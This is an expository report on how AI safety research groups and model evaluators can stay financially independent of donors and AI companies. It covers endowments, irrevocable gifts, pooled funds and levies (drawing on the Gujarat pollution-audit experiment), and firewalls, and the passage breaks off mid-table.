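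The break was not permanent. In July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new funding scheme, and Moskovitz agreed to contribute about $5 million to its first round.

### The cost of finding more donors

More donors mean more applications, reports and meetings. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduced a public database of AI safety projects, describes groups answering the same questions, worded slightly differently, on five funders' application forms and explaining the same work to each funder by email.

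Smaller grants add to the work of fundraising. Coefficient Giving's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, based on Manifund's figures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 grants averaged $390,000, so a group would need four or five of them to replace one average grant from Coefficient Giving. Smaller grants can also take longer to arrive. The fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30. By contrast, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

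Groups can't always choose to have more donors. By Manifund's account, none of the five largest funders takes general applications, although Coefficient Giving invites proposals for some kinds of work. The six that do accept them expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Funders can help groups find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists how much more the fund's evaluators would have recommended for various groups, so that other donors could fund them.

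### Donors who think alike

Splitting a group's funding equally among ten donors can reduce the chance of a disastrous loss, although the expected loss stays the same if each is as likely to leave as a single donor would be. If each donor has a 10% chance of leaving over a finding, a group with a single donor has a one in ten chance of losing everything. With ten donors who decide independently, the chance of losing at least half the budget is about one in 600. If all ten would react the same way, the chance of losing everything is again one in ten.

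When the ten donors decide separately, the chance that at least one leaves is 65%, compared with 10% for the single donor. Each departure costs only a tenth of the budget, but researchers who hate to lose any donor might become more cautious.

AI safety donors often share advisers and evaluators. Coefficient Giving advises more than twenty individual donors on AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before. A new donor who follows its advice brings new money but relies on the same judgment about which research is worth funding. Two of the nine evaluators the Survival and Flourishing Fund named in 2025, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

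Donors who share a grant process may leave together. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found contrary to its values. Its funders declined to pay the rest of the recommended sum, so having Moskovitz as a funder alongside Tallinn had not given Wentworth a second, independent source of support.

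Differences in donors' politics, location and motives matter as much as their number. The Astralis Foundation raises money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, says that none of them dominates, and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. METR's supporters, according to itbb, include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual AI safety network. A finding that embarrassed people close to Anthropic might upset some AI safety donors, but a foundation with no ties to the company would have much less reason to stop giving.

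## Endowments and irrevocable gifts

Even a donor with no ties to AI companies can decide to stop giving. This is less of a threat to a research group that already owns the money or has a legal right to it. Both the terms of a gift and its source therefore matter.

### What power each kind of gift leaves the donor

An outright gift is the simplest form of irrevocable gift. Once the money arrives, the group owns it and can spend it on anything within its charitable purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in grants of this kind to 163 community non-profits, which can use any company's AI tools or none. The donor keeps no legal power over an outright gift but can decline to make another.

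The recipient of a restricted gift must spend it on a stated purpose, such as a study of deception in AI models. The donor usually can't reclaim the money while the recipient keeps to that purpose, but has already influenced the research agenda by choosing the purpose.

Whether a group can enforce a multi-year pledge depends on the pledge's wording and local law. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic told investors its co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. Funders also make pledges to whole fields, as the Hewlett Foundation (2026) did when it committed $100 million over five years to work on the security risks of AI and other new technologies. The foundation still chooses each recipient, so no single group can count on the money.

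The donor of an endowment gives up the capital for good but can limit what the returns pay for. The University of Edinburgh (2026) invests many such gifts together in a £605 million fund that dates from 1955. It tries to preserve the capital's value after inflation and spends the income on the purposes attached to each gift.

A group can also spend both the capital and the returns over a set term, such as ten years. The donor of such a spend-down fund has no more power than the donor of an endowment until the money runs low. The group then has to ask for more, and again fears offending a funder.

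Donor-advised funds, which are popular with technology workers, can make a gift look more secure than it is. The donor makes an irrevocable gift to a sponsoring charity, then advises that charity on which groups should receive the money. No research group has a right to the money, and American law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything in a given year.

### How much money a group needs

Suppose a group spends $10 million a year and wants to live on an endowment. If it spends 4% of the capital each year, it needs:

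*$10 million ÷ 0.04 = $250 million*

A fund that only has to last ten years can be much smaller, because the group spends the capital too. If the fund earns 5% a year and the group draws its budget at the end of each year, it needs:

*$10 million × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.05 = $77 million*

The budget for the tenth year, for instance, needs only $6.1 million today, because that sum grows to $10 million by then.

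Both figures assume that the group's costs stay the same. If costs grow by 3% a year from $10 million in the first year, the ten-year fund has to be larger:

*$10 million × (1 − (1.03 ÷ 1.05)¹⁰) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $87 million*

AI safety groups compete with AI companies for staff, so their costs could grow much faster than prices in general. A group that spends 4% of its endowment each year can keep up only if its investments earn that 4% plus the growth in its costs.

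| Yearly growth in costs | Ten-year fund, at a 5% return | Return that a $250 million endowment needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $77 million | 4% |
| 3% | $87 million | 7% |
| 8% | $108 million | 12% |

Few investors can count on 12% a year for decades. An endowment that earned 5% while costs grew by 3% would still pay out a little more each year, but after twenty years it would cover only about 68% of what the original budget paid for. The group would have to shrink or go back to donors. A ten-year fund of $77 million would run out in the ninth year if costs grew by 3%, and in the eighth if they grew by 8%.

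Returns also vary from year to year. If a $250 million endowment lost 30% of its value, a 4% payout would fall from $10 million to $7 million. Many endowments limit such drops by basing spending on their average value over several years. With a three-year average, the first payout after the loss would be $9 million.

An endowment takes much more money than a fund that is spent down over a fixed period to support the same annual budget. If METR received all $71 million of its recent commitments at once and put the money in an endowment, a 4% payout would provide $2.8 million a year, about a third of its 2024 spending. If METR instead spent the money down over ten years while earning a 5% return, it would have $9.2 million a year, more than it spent in 2024.

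A $250 million endowment would also have taken 44% of what Manifund's thirteen funders gave to the whole field in 2025. The same sum could pay for three groups of that size for ten years. People who expect the most dangerous period of AI development to come within a decade have a good reason to prefer the three groups, since most of the endowment's capital would still be unspent at the end of the decade.

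### The Wellcome Trust

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, is an unusually clear case of a funder that stopped depending on one company. When Sir Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he left the Trust all the shares in the drug company he had co-founded. According to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*, the company was the Trust's only asset for the next half-century. During that time, Trust-funded research showing that one of the company's main drugs was harmful could have reduced the Trust's income.

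In the 1980s the trustees grew worried about having all their investments in one company, The Independent reported. In February 1986 they listed it on the stock market and sold just over a quarter of their shares, raising about £200 million, according to the Wellcome Collection. The Independent's article on the split puts the sale at 21%. A second sale, in 1992, raised £2.3 billion. The trustees needed the High Court's permission for it, and The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992) reported that the court allowed them to cut their stake from 73.6% to 25%. They sold 39.5% of the company, which would have left them with about 34%.

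The Trust sold its remaining shares to the rival company Glaxo in 1995. Wilkie (1995), in *A Wellcome injection of funds*, put the Trust's wealth after the sale at £6.8 billion, more than any other medical research charity had. The deal left the Trust with 4.7% of the merged company, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*, so it kept a link to the industry. By 1999 it had £12 billion and spent £400 million a year, or 3.3% of its capital.

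Wellcome now writes that the sales "gave the Wellcome Trust financial independence", and its investments were worth about £38 billion when it published that account. But the trustees sold to reduce investment risk, and protecting research findings is not among their reported motives. The case is good evidence that a foundation can end its dependence on a company's shares. The process can be slow, though. The Trust held its shares for five decades and then took nine years to sell them.

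### The Scott Trust and the Guardian

The Scott Trust owns the company that publishes the Guardian, a British newspaper. Guardian Media Group's *Annual Report* (2025) gives the Trust's purpose as securing the paper's "financial and editorial independence" for ever. Much of the Trust's endowment came from the group's 2007 sale of a minority stake in Trader Media Group, a publisher of car advertisements. The fund started with £200 million of the proceeds (Scott Trust, 2018), and its managers began investing in mid-2008, during the financial crisis.

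The Guardian still loses money. *The Guardian, largest non-profit newspaper in the world*, a forum summary of its 2024/25 accounts, gives revenue of £275.9 million and a cash outflow of £24.3 million, down from £36.5 million the year before. An endowment with a 4% payout would need about £610 million to cover £24.3 million every year. Readers, advertisers and other customers pay for most of the journalism, so the endowment mainly lets the paper survive a shortfall. An AI evaluator could similarly use a modest endowment to replace a lost donor's funding while it looks for new donors.

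The Trust has also had to protect the capital from the organisation it supports. Since 2024, a separate subsidiary has held the investments, which separates their management from the newspaper group's (Scott Trust Endowment, 2025). Without this separation, managers facing a difficult year could be tempted to spend the capital and leave their successors dependent on donors.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

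In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a large number of Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Shiba Inu is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on its popularity online. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute sold its tokens for around $500 million, although Buterin had expected at most $10–25 million. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) attributes a combined total of nearly $500 million to the institute and another recipient, CryptoRelief. Both accounts come from cryptocurrency exchanges' news feeds, so the institute's exact share is uncertain.

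In March 2026 Buterin said he was no longer closely aligned with the institute. He objected that it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He also thought some of its proposed safeguards for AI models and biosynthesis tools were too fragile, and warned that aggressive campaigns might cause a backlash.

Buterin could criticise the institute, but there is no sign that he could take the money back. Lightcone was far more vulnerable when Good Ventures withdrew. The institute was also lucky to sell the tokens for at least twenty times what Buterin had expected, if BingX's figures are right. A group that kept the tokens would have depended on the price of a memecoin instead of on a donor.

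### The FTX claims

A donor cannot take back an irrevocable gift, but the donor's creditors may be able to recover it if the donor goes bankrupt. FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent funder of AI safety, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company's estate reclaim some payments the company made before it failed, including gifts. FTX's estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without litigation.

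GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another non-profit, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it on to charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. In May 2024 GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, which protected the charities from claims for the money they had received.

Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reported that FTX's bankruptcy estate wanted to examine the exchange's payments to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches and campaigns on AI risk.

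The FTX claims had nothing to do with research findings, but such claims affect independence because an unexpected debt can push a group towards whichever donor can pay quickly. A reserve of unrestricted money helps, as it did for GiveWell. An endowment from a donor who later goes bankrupt could be especially vulnerable, since most of the capital would still be there for creditors to claim.

### Gifts of AI company shares

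Many of the largest gifts to AI safety may soon come as shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders' giving pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and $112 billion at the listing price a few weeks later.

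The share price also fell quickly, from $97.17 at the first day's close to $87.64 two trading days later. If a group had received $250 million in shares at the first closing price, its endowment would have shrunk to about $225 million, and a 4% annual payout would have fallen from $10 million to about $9 million.

Such a fall is a particular problem for a group that studies Anthropic, because its own report could cause one. Suppose the group's whole $250 million endowment is in Anthropic shares, and its researchers see a 20% chance that an unfavourable report will cut the price by 10%. The expected cost of publishing is:

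*0.20 × 0.10 × $250 million = $5 million*

That is half a year's budget, and the group would lose it even if every donor liked the report. If Anthropic made up only 5% of the portfolio, the expected cost would be $250,000. Epoch AI's reason for owning AI stocks is that they should rise when its work matters most. This supports a broad holding across the industry much better than a large stake in one company under study.

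The obvious remedy is to sell the shares as soon as they arrive, as the Wellcome trustees eventually did. Lockups, which bar holders of new shares from selling for a set period, delay this. They last up to 180 days for most Anthropic employees and up to 365 days for the founders. A group that has budgeted around a promised gift of shares is exposed to changes in their price before it owns any.

Employees' gifts also bring in company money. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme, and Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gave a research group $1 million in shares and the match went to the same group, Anthropic would add $3 million. A rule that allows donations from employees but refuses company money would have to exclude the match.

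UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which could lead the company to give about $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of this would go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. One percent of the combined $76 billion would exceed the $566 million that Manifund counted for the whole field in 2025.

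The founders may also keep control of Anthropic after giving away most of their shares. They jointly own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each can sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing a say in how those votes are cast. A group that accepted a founder's gift could therefore be taking money from someone who still helps decide whether its evaluators get access to the next model.

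Anthropic's own fund leaves even more power with the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not set it up as a charity, so any grant to a research group would be company money. The company has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* notes that it had not yet explained how it would govern the fund.

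The OpenAI Foundation is a separate non-profit, but its wealth depends on OpenAI. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) puts its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly shares in OpenAI. An AI system wrote the article from public information, so its figures are only a rough guide. The article reports that the foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, nearly all to community non-profits, and approved $1 billion in eight months of 2026. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets, while a 4% payout would be $6.7 billion a year. The foundation may be spending slowly because OpenAI's shares are hard to sell before the company lists. It names "AI resilience", which covers technical work to reduce AI's risks, as one of its first three priorities.

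Groups that receive grants paid out of AI shares are also financially exposed to AI companies, even if they own no shares. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research helped investigate OpenAI's models while relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public.

### Independence and accountability

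Critics can argue that endowments protect a group from criticism it deserves. A group that has to raise money every few years must persuade somebody that its work is useful. An endowed group could keep testing AI models with outdated methods for decades, and its trustees, who often choose their own successors, might not notice or mind. Buterin makes this kind of complaint, since he thinks the institute has spent his gift on the wrong things and he can't do much about it.

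But accountability to a donor is a poor substitute for accountability to the public, because a donor who can correct a group that has gone wrong can also punish one that has found something embarrassing. Readers will see the institute's freedom as a failure or as the purpose of an irrevocable gift, depending on whether they agree with Buterin or the institute.

Endowments also leave some power with donors, even after they die. The Wellcome Trust still supported the history of medicine in the 1990s because Sir Henry Wellcome had asked for it. That did little harm, but a gift restricted to one method of testing AI models could become useless within a few years. A donor who wants to protect independence should define the purpose broadly and let the trustees change the methods.

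The trustees acquire much of the power that the donor gives up. They can cut a team's budget or replace its director, so researchers could censor themselves for fear of the board instead of the donor. Outsiders can at least watch what trustees do. The Wellcome trustees had to convince a court before their largest sale, and the Scott Trust's chair publishes letters about its work, including one on its restorative justice programme and journalism bursaries (Scott Trust, 2024). The Scott Trust's directors include the Guardian's editor, Katharine Viner (Scott Trust, 2025). This gives journalists a voice in decisions about the money, but she also helps govern the body that owns her newspaper.

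None of these cases shows that endowed researchers are more candid. Wellcome and the Guardian are famous partly because their endowments survived, and endowed institutions that became timid or irrelevant attract less attention. A fair test would compare what endowed and grant-funded groups published about the same products.

For most AI safety groups, a spend-down fund is probably a better use of money than an endowment. A donor could irrevocably give $87 million in cash to pay for ten years of work, with costs growing 3% a year. Reviewers whom the donor did not choose could judge the group's work in the seventh year, leaving three years to find new money or close in an orderly way. The review would keep some outside pressure on the group without letting the donor react to a single report. A company could make such a gift too. It could not stop the payments over an unwelcome finding, but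 it would still have chosen which researchers to support.

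## Pooled funds and levies

A pooled fund is meant to take the choice of researchers away from the companies and donors who pay for the work. Some contributions are voluntary, and those required by law are called levies.

### Three decisions

Whoever sets up a pooled fund has to decide who pays in and by what rule, who chooses the recipients, and who pays them. A company that controls any one of these decisions can use it to influence the research.

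Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post, shows why control over contributions matters. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and a separate set of trustees must consent before anyone can end one, so Meta can't dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, which gives members who want the board to survive some reason to avoid displeasing the company.

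Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a firm, and the firm always pays for it. Sometimes the regulator appoints the reviewer and sometimes the firm does. When the firm chooses, it can look for someone lenient. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the credit ratings that came before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that couldn't get the top rating for a bundle of mortgages from one agency went to another.

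Control over payment is easier to overlook. Suppose an independent committee chose the imagined group that studies deception, but the company under test paid the group's invoices. The company could pay late, dispute the bill or offer extra for a more favorable report. If the fund pays a fixed fee instead, the company can do none of this openly. A fixed fee also protects the company, because an evaluator that was sure of the job and could set its own fee might demand a large sum for a favorable report.

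When an outside body makes all three decisions, an angry payer does much less damage to any one group. Suppose five companies each put $10 million a year into a fund that gives ten groups $5 million each, and one company leaves over one group's report. If the fund cuts every grant equally, that group loses $1 million, whereas it would have lost all $5 million if the company had funded it directly. But the other nine groups also lose $1 million each, though they had nothing to do with the report. They may resent this, and the fund's managers may hesitate to choose that group again.

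### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this kind of arrangement comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

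Those safeguards didn't work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers designed a new system with the regulator and tested it on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat. They randomly assigned about half to use the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one.

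| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checking | None | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy |

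The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the pool paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges', 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

The plants did not pay into the pool. The researchers raised the money, so they tested random selection of auditors and payment by a third party, but not collecting money from the audited companies.

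To compare the two systems, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system late in the second year, without warning the auditors that this might happen. In those plants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The results were worse for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. In the colleges' measurements, 19% of readings fell in that range.

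Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks, so some false reporting continued.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the new system probably did not just attract more honest firms. A stricter comparison of the gap between each firm's readings and the colleges' shows a similar improvement, but its p-value is 0.12, so this evidence is weaker.

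About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, as was the rise of under three percentage points in the share of readings within the limit.

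The cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator acted most harshly against them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70% of the time when readings were over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the limit. The average drop also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though there were good reasons to think those readings were real.

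Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive". The cost estimate includes only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Why the parts cannot be told apart

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the comparison measures the combined effect of random assignment, the pool, the re-checks and the bonus. Testing each change separately would have needed many more plants.

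Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still invent the numbers. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning clients, even with re-checks and a central pool. An auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the cost of the measurements.

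The study has some weaker evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a client re-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check those too. Both findings suggest that checking results matters, but neither comes from a randomised comparison. The study does not show that paying from a pool helps on its own, although the pool is the part that proposals for AI borrow most readily.

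Gujarat adopted only some of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped pay for the study, the regulator's leaders in 2012 approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors. The changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from a research centre that runs field experiments, describes random assignment and re-checks as "part of those tested". Neither source lists the central pool among the changes. India has since issued national audit rules. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* welcomes the possibility that they will lead to random allocation but says independence also requires pooled payment.

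J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* suggests that versions of these reforms would probably work in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues are more cautious, and AI differs from pollution in important ways. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get nearly the same answer, but two teams that test a model for deception may disagree because they define deception differently. A second team can still check the first team's result by running the same conversations on the same version of the model and applying the same definition, but both teams would then share any flaw in the method.

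Random assignment is also harder in AI. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements, so one certified firm could replace another, but few AI evaluators are interchangeable. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and the same would apply to an evaluator who has to learn how a company trains and deploys its models. Finally, honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat, where the state was willing to cut off a factory's electricity. An AI company that faces no penalty for poor evaluation results has less reason to change its model.

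### Compulsory payments

The law determines who pays a levy. Italy charges drug companies on their promotion of medicines and uses the money for independent trials, and Britain introduced a levy on gambling companies in 2025. A drug company that dislikes one of the Italian trials can't withhold its contribution. But the payers can still have influence if they help choose the projects, so the law also has to specify who chooses them.

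Kalkar and colleagues take two American fees as models for AI. A fee on listed companies funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors and can take legal action against companies that don't pay. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials.

These precedents are limited because both fees pay only for regulators. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and drug companies still run many of the trials that the agency reviews. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. A levy that paid for AI evaluations themselves would therefore go further than either American model, and the Gujarat experiment is better evidence for it.

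### Existing funds for AI safety research

AI companies already pay into shared funds voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, has an AI Safety Fund that combines company and philanthropic money. Tech Policy Press reports that the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, initially ran the fund independently. This distanced the companies from grant decisions, but they had set up the arrangement themselves and no law required them to keep it. If an industry body chose the grants instead, the companies would regain much of the influence they lose under an independent manager.

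The Alignment Project gives companies less say. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, created it to fund work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is up to about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. Government, philanthropic and other industry funders provided the rest. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing resources and expert support.

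The institute selects the projects. OpenAI says that its money does not influence the selection and only lets the fund support more of the already-vetted projects. The timing makes this more believable, because experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals before OpenAI announced its grant. A fund could make this order a rule by accepting company money only after reviewers have ranked the proposals.

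OpenAI's announcement mentions no right to approve results or delay publication. However, OpenAI can still decline to contribute to the next round, and the institute will know that a large share of the last one came from OpenAI. A group studying deception in OpenAI's models would be safer applying to this fund than to OpenAI itself, because OpenAI could not single it out for retaliation without the institute's help.

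OpenAI also influenced the research agenda by choosing to support the Alignment Project, which covers subjects such as game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. In the announcement, OpenAI argues that frontier companies are especially well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders are valuable for conceptual and theoretical work. This is a fair description of who has the equipment, but if every company gave on this basis, outside researchers would have plenty of money for theory and little for testing the companies' own products.

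If the government controls the selection, it may itself put pressure on researchers. Government funders accounted for most of the pressure that researchers reported to McCrabb and colleagues, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may not want a report that embarrasses one of them.

### Proposals for a shared assessment fund

Evaluating a particular company's model is harder to fund fairly than alignment research because the company has much more at stake in the result. Tech Policy Press proposes an assessment fund to which each frontier AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 figures, each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

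Charging companies a fixed percentage of their capital spending is a good way to keep them from influencing evaluators, because the amount owed doesn't depend on what the evaluators find and grows as the company builds more. At 0.05%, a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. But capital spending is a poor base for the levy. Some companies build their own data centres, while others mostly rent computing power, which accountants usually treat as a running cost. Two companies could therefore train equally dangerous models and pay very different amounts. A levy on all AI development spending, including rented computing power, would be fairer.

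An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose assessors and pay them. It would reassign assessors after a set period with one company and give them a protected way to report interference. It would also keep a list of approved evaluation methods, written with input from industry, academics and non-profits. Companies could regain influence through this list without choosing the assessors. If the list favoured short, blunt questions over long conversations, it would exclude the teams most likely to find deception.

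Kalkar and colleagues set out a fuller payment model for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against defined requirements. They want legislators to make companies pay into a fund in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, including how many model families a company has, how much they change and how complex the assessment is. A separate public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and independent auditors would publish a review of its accounts each year.

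One organisation would license the evaluators. A fund administrator would operate under it, with a separate governing board that excluded companies and evaluators. The administrator would collect the money and hire evaluators through a committee whose members served fixed terms and stepped aside when they had a conflict of interest. Evaluators would bid by submitting a work plan. The committee would reject bids that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the cost of the rest. It could also rotate the work among qualified bidders. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

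The administrator would pay in stages, for example when an evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered the final report. Evaluators could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The second rule is sensible, since a bonus for each fault would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would still comply with both rules, because it rewarded agreement with an independent measurement, whether or not the reading was favourable.

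Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting models and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. The reserve is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks and may be the most valuable part of the proposal. The licensing organisation would also inspect a random sample of completed evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and those that drew credible complaints. Evaluators whose work fell short would have to redo it at their own expense and could lose their licence.

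The proposal combines most of the Gujarat package, but no one has tested it on AI, and several of the bodies it needs don't exist yet. Some of its authors also work for organisations that could earn money from such a fund, which justifies examining the details but not dismissing them.

### When payers can leave

The main objection to a voluntary fund is that companies can stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues raise it against both Meta's trust and the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay sliding-scale fees to improve safety in garment factories. The Accord can charge only the brands that sign it.

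One departure can lead to more. In the example of five companies that each pay $10 million, if one left, the other four would each have to pay $12.5 million to keep the fund at its original size, while a competitor paid nothing and possibly faced no evaluation. The fund's managers can foresee this, so they have a reason to keep the least committed company happy, which gives that company influence beyond its share of the funding.

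Voluntary schemes sometimes last. According to Tech Policy Press, after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Those owners had a strong interest in honest inspections because a faulty boiler could wreck their own premises. An AI company has less of this incentive, because much of the damage from a dangerous model could fall on other people. It may still want its rivals to be evaluated honestly if an accident at one company would bring strict rules for all of them.

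Contracts can slow a company's departure. A fund could require companies to pay several years ahead, or build a reserve from early contributions. With one year's spending ($50 million) in reserve, the fund in the example could lose one company and still pay every grant in full for five years. A company that left over a particular report would then not cause an immediate cut in funding, but the reserve would not help if all five companies left together.

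Legislation is the stronger solution, but it has to require companies to be evaluated as well as to pay. California's 2026 law on verification organisations lets evaluators seek official recognition but doesn't require any company to use them. If companies had to pay into a fund but could decline to be evaluated, those that declined would be paying for research on rivals that agreed. Kalkar and colleagues also worry about the voluntary accord that leading AI companies and the Trump administration have endorsed, since it leaves companies free to choose who checks them.

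A compulsory fund can also lose its independence, though more slowly. Companies can lobby legislators to lower the fee, or press the public body that approves the budget each year. Public money can make up part of any loss, as it does at the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers. But the government then gains a say as well. A formula written into law, such as a fixed share of development spending, would leave less to negotiate each year than a budget that needs official approval.

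Evaluators can become afraid to offend the fund. An evaluator that got all its income from the fund would have a concentration index of 1, the highest possible, however many companies paid in. If Kalkar and colleagues' fund were the only buyer of evaluations, losing its committee's confidence would be worse for an evaluator than losing any single client is now. Published selection rules, a right of appeal, and income from donors unconnected to the fund would help.

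## Firewalls and independent boards

A pooled fund can stop a company from choosing its evaluators, but every research group still has people who deal with donors. If those people also decide what the group studies and publishes, a donor's preferences can influence the research without the donor asking for anything. A firewall keeps the people who deal with donors from making research decisions, and an independent board is supposed to maintain it even when breaking it would bring in money.

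### What a firewall separates

Suppose a donor who funds 40% of the deception study tells the group's fundraiser over lunch that she hopes the next report will be "constructive". The remark does no harm if the fundraiser has no say over the report and no reason to repeat the remark, but it can do a lot if the fundraiser also edits the report.

| Job | Who should do it | How the firewall might fail |
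|---|---|---|
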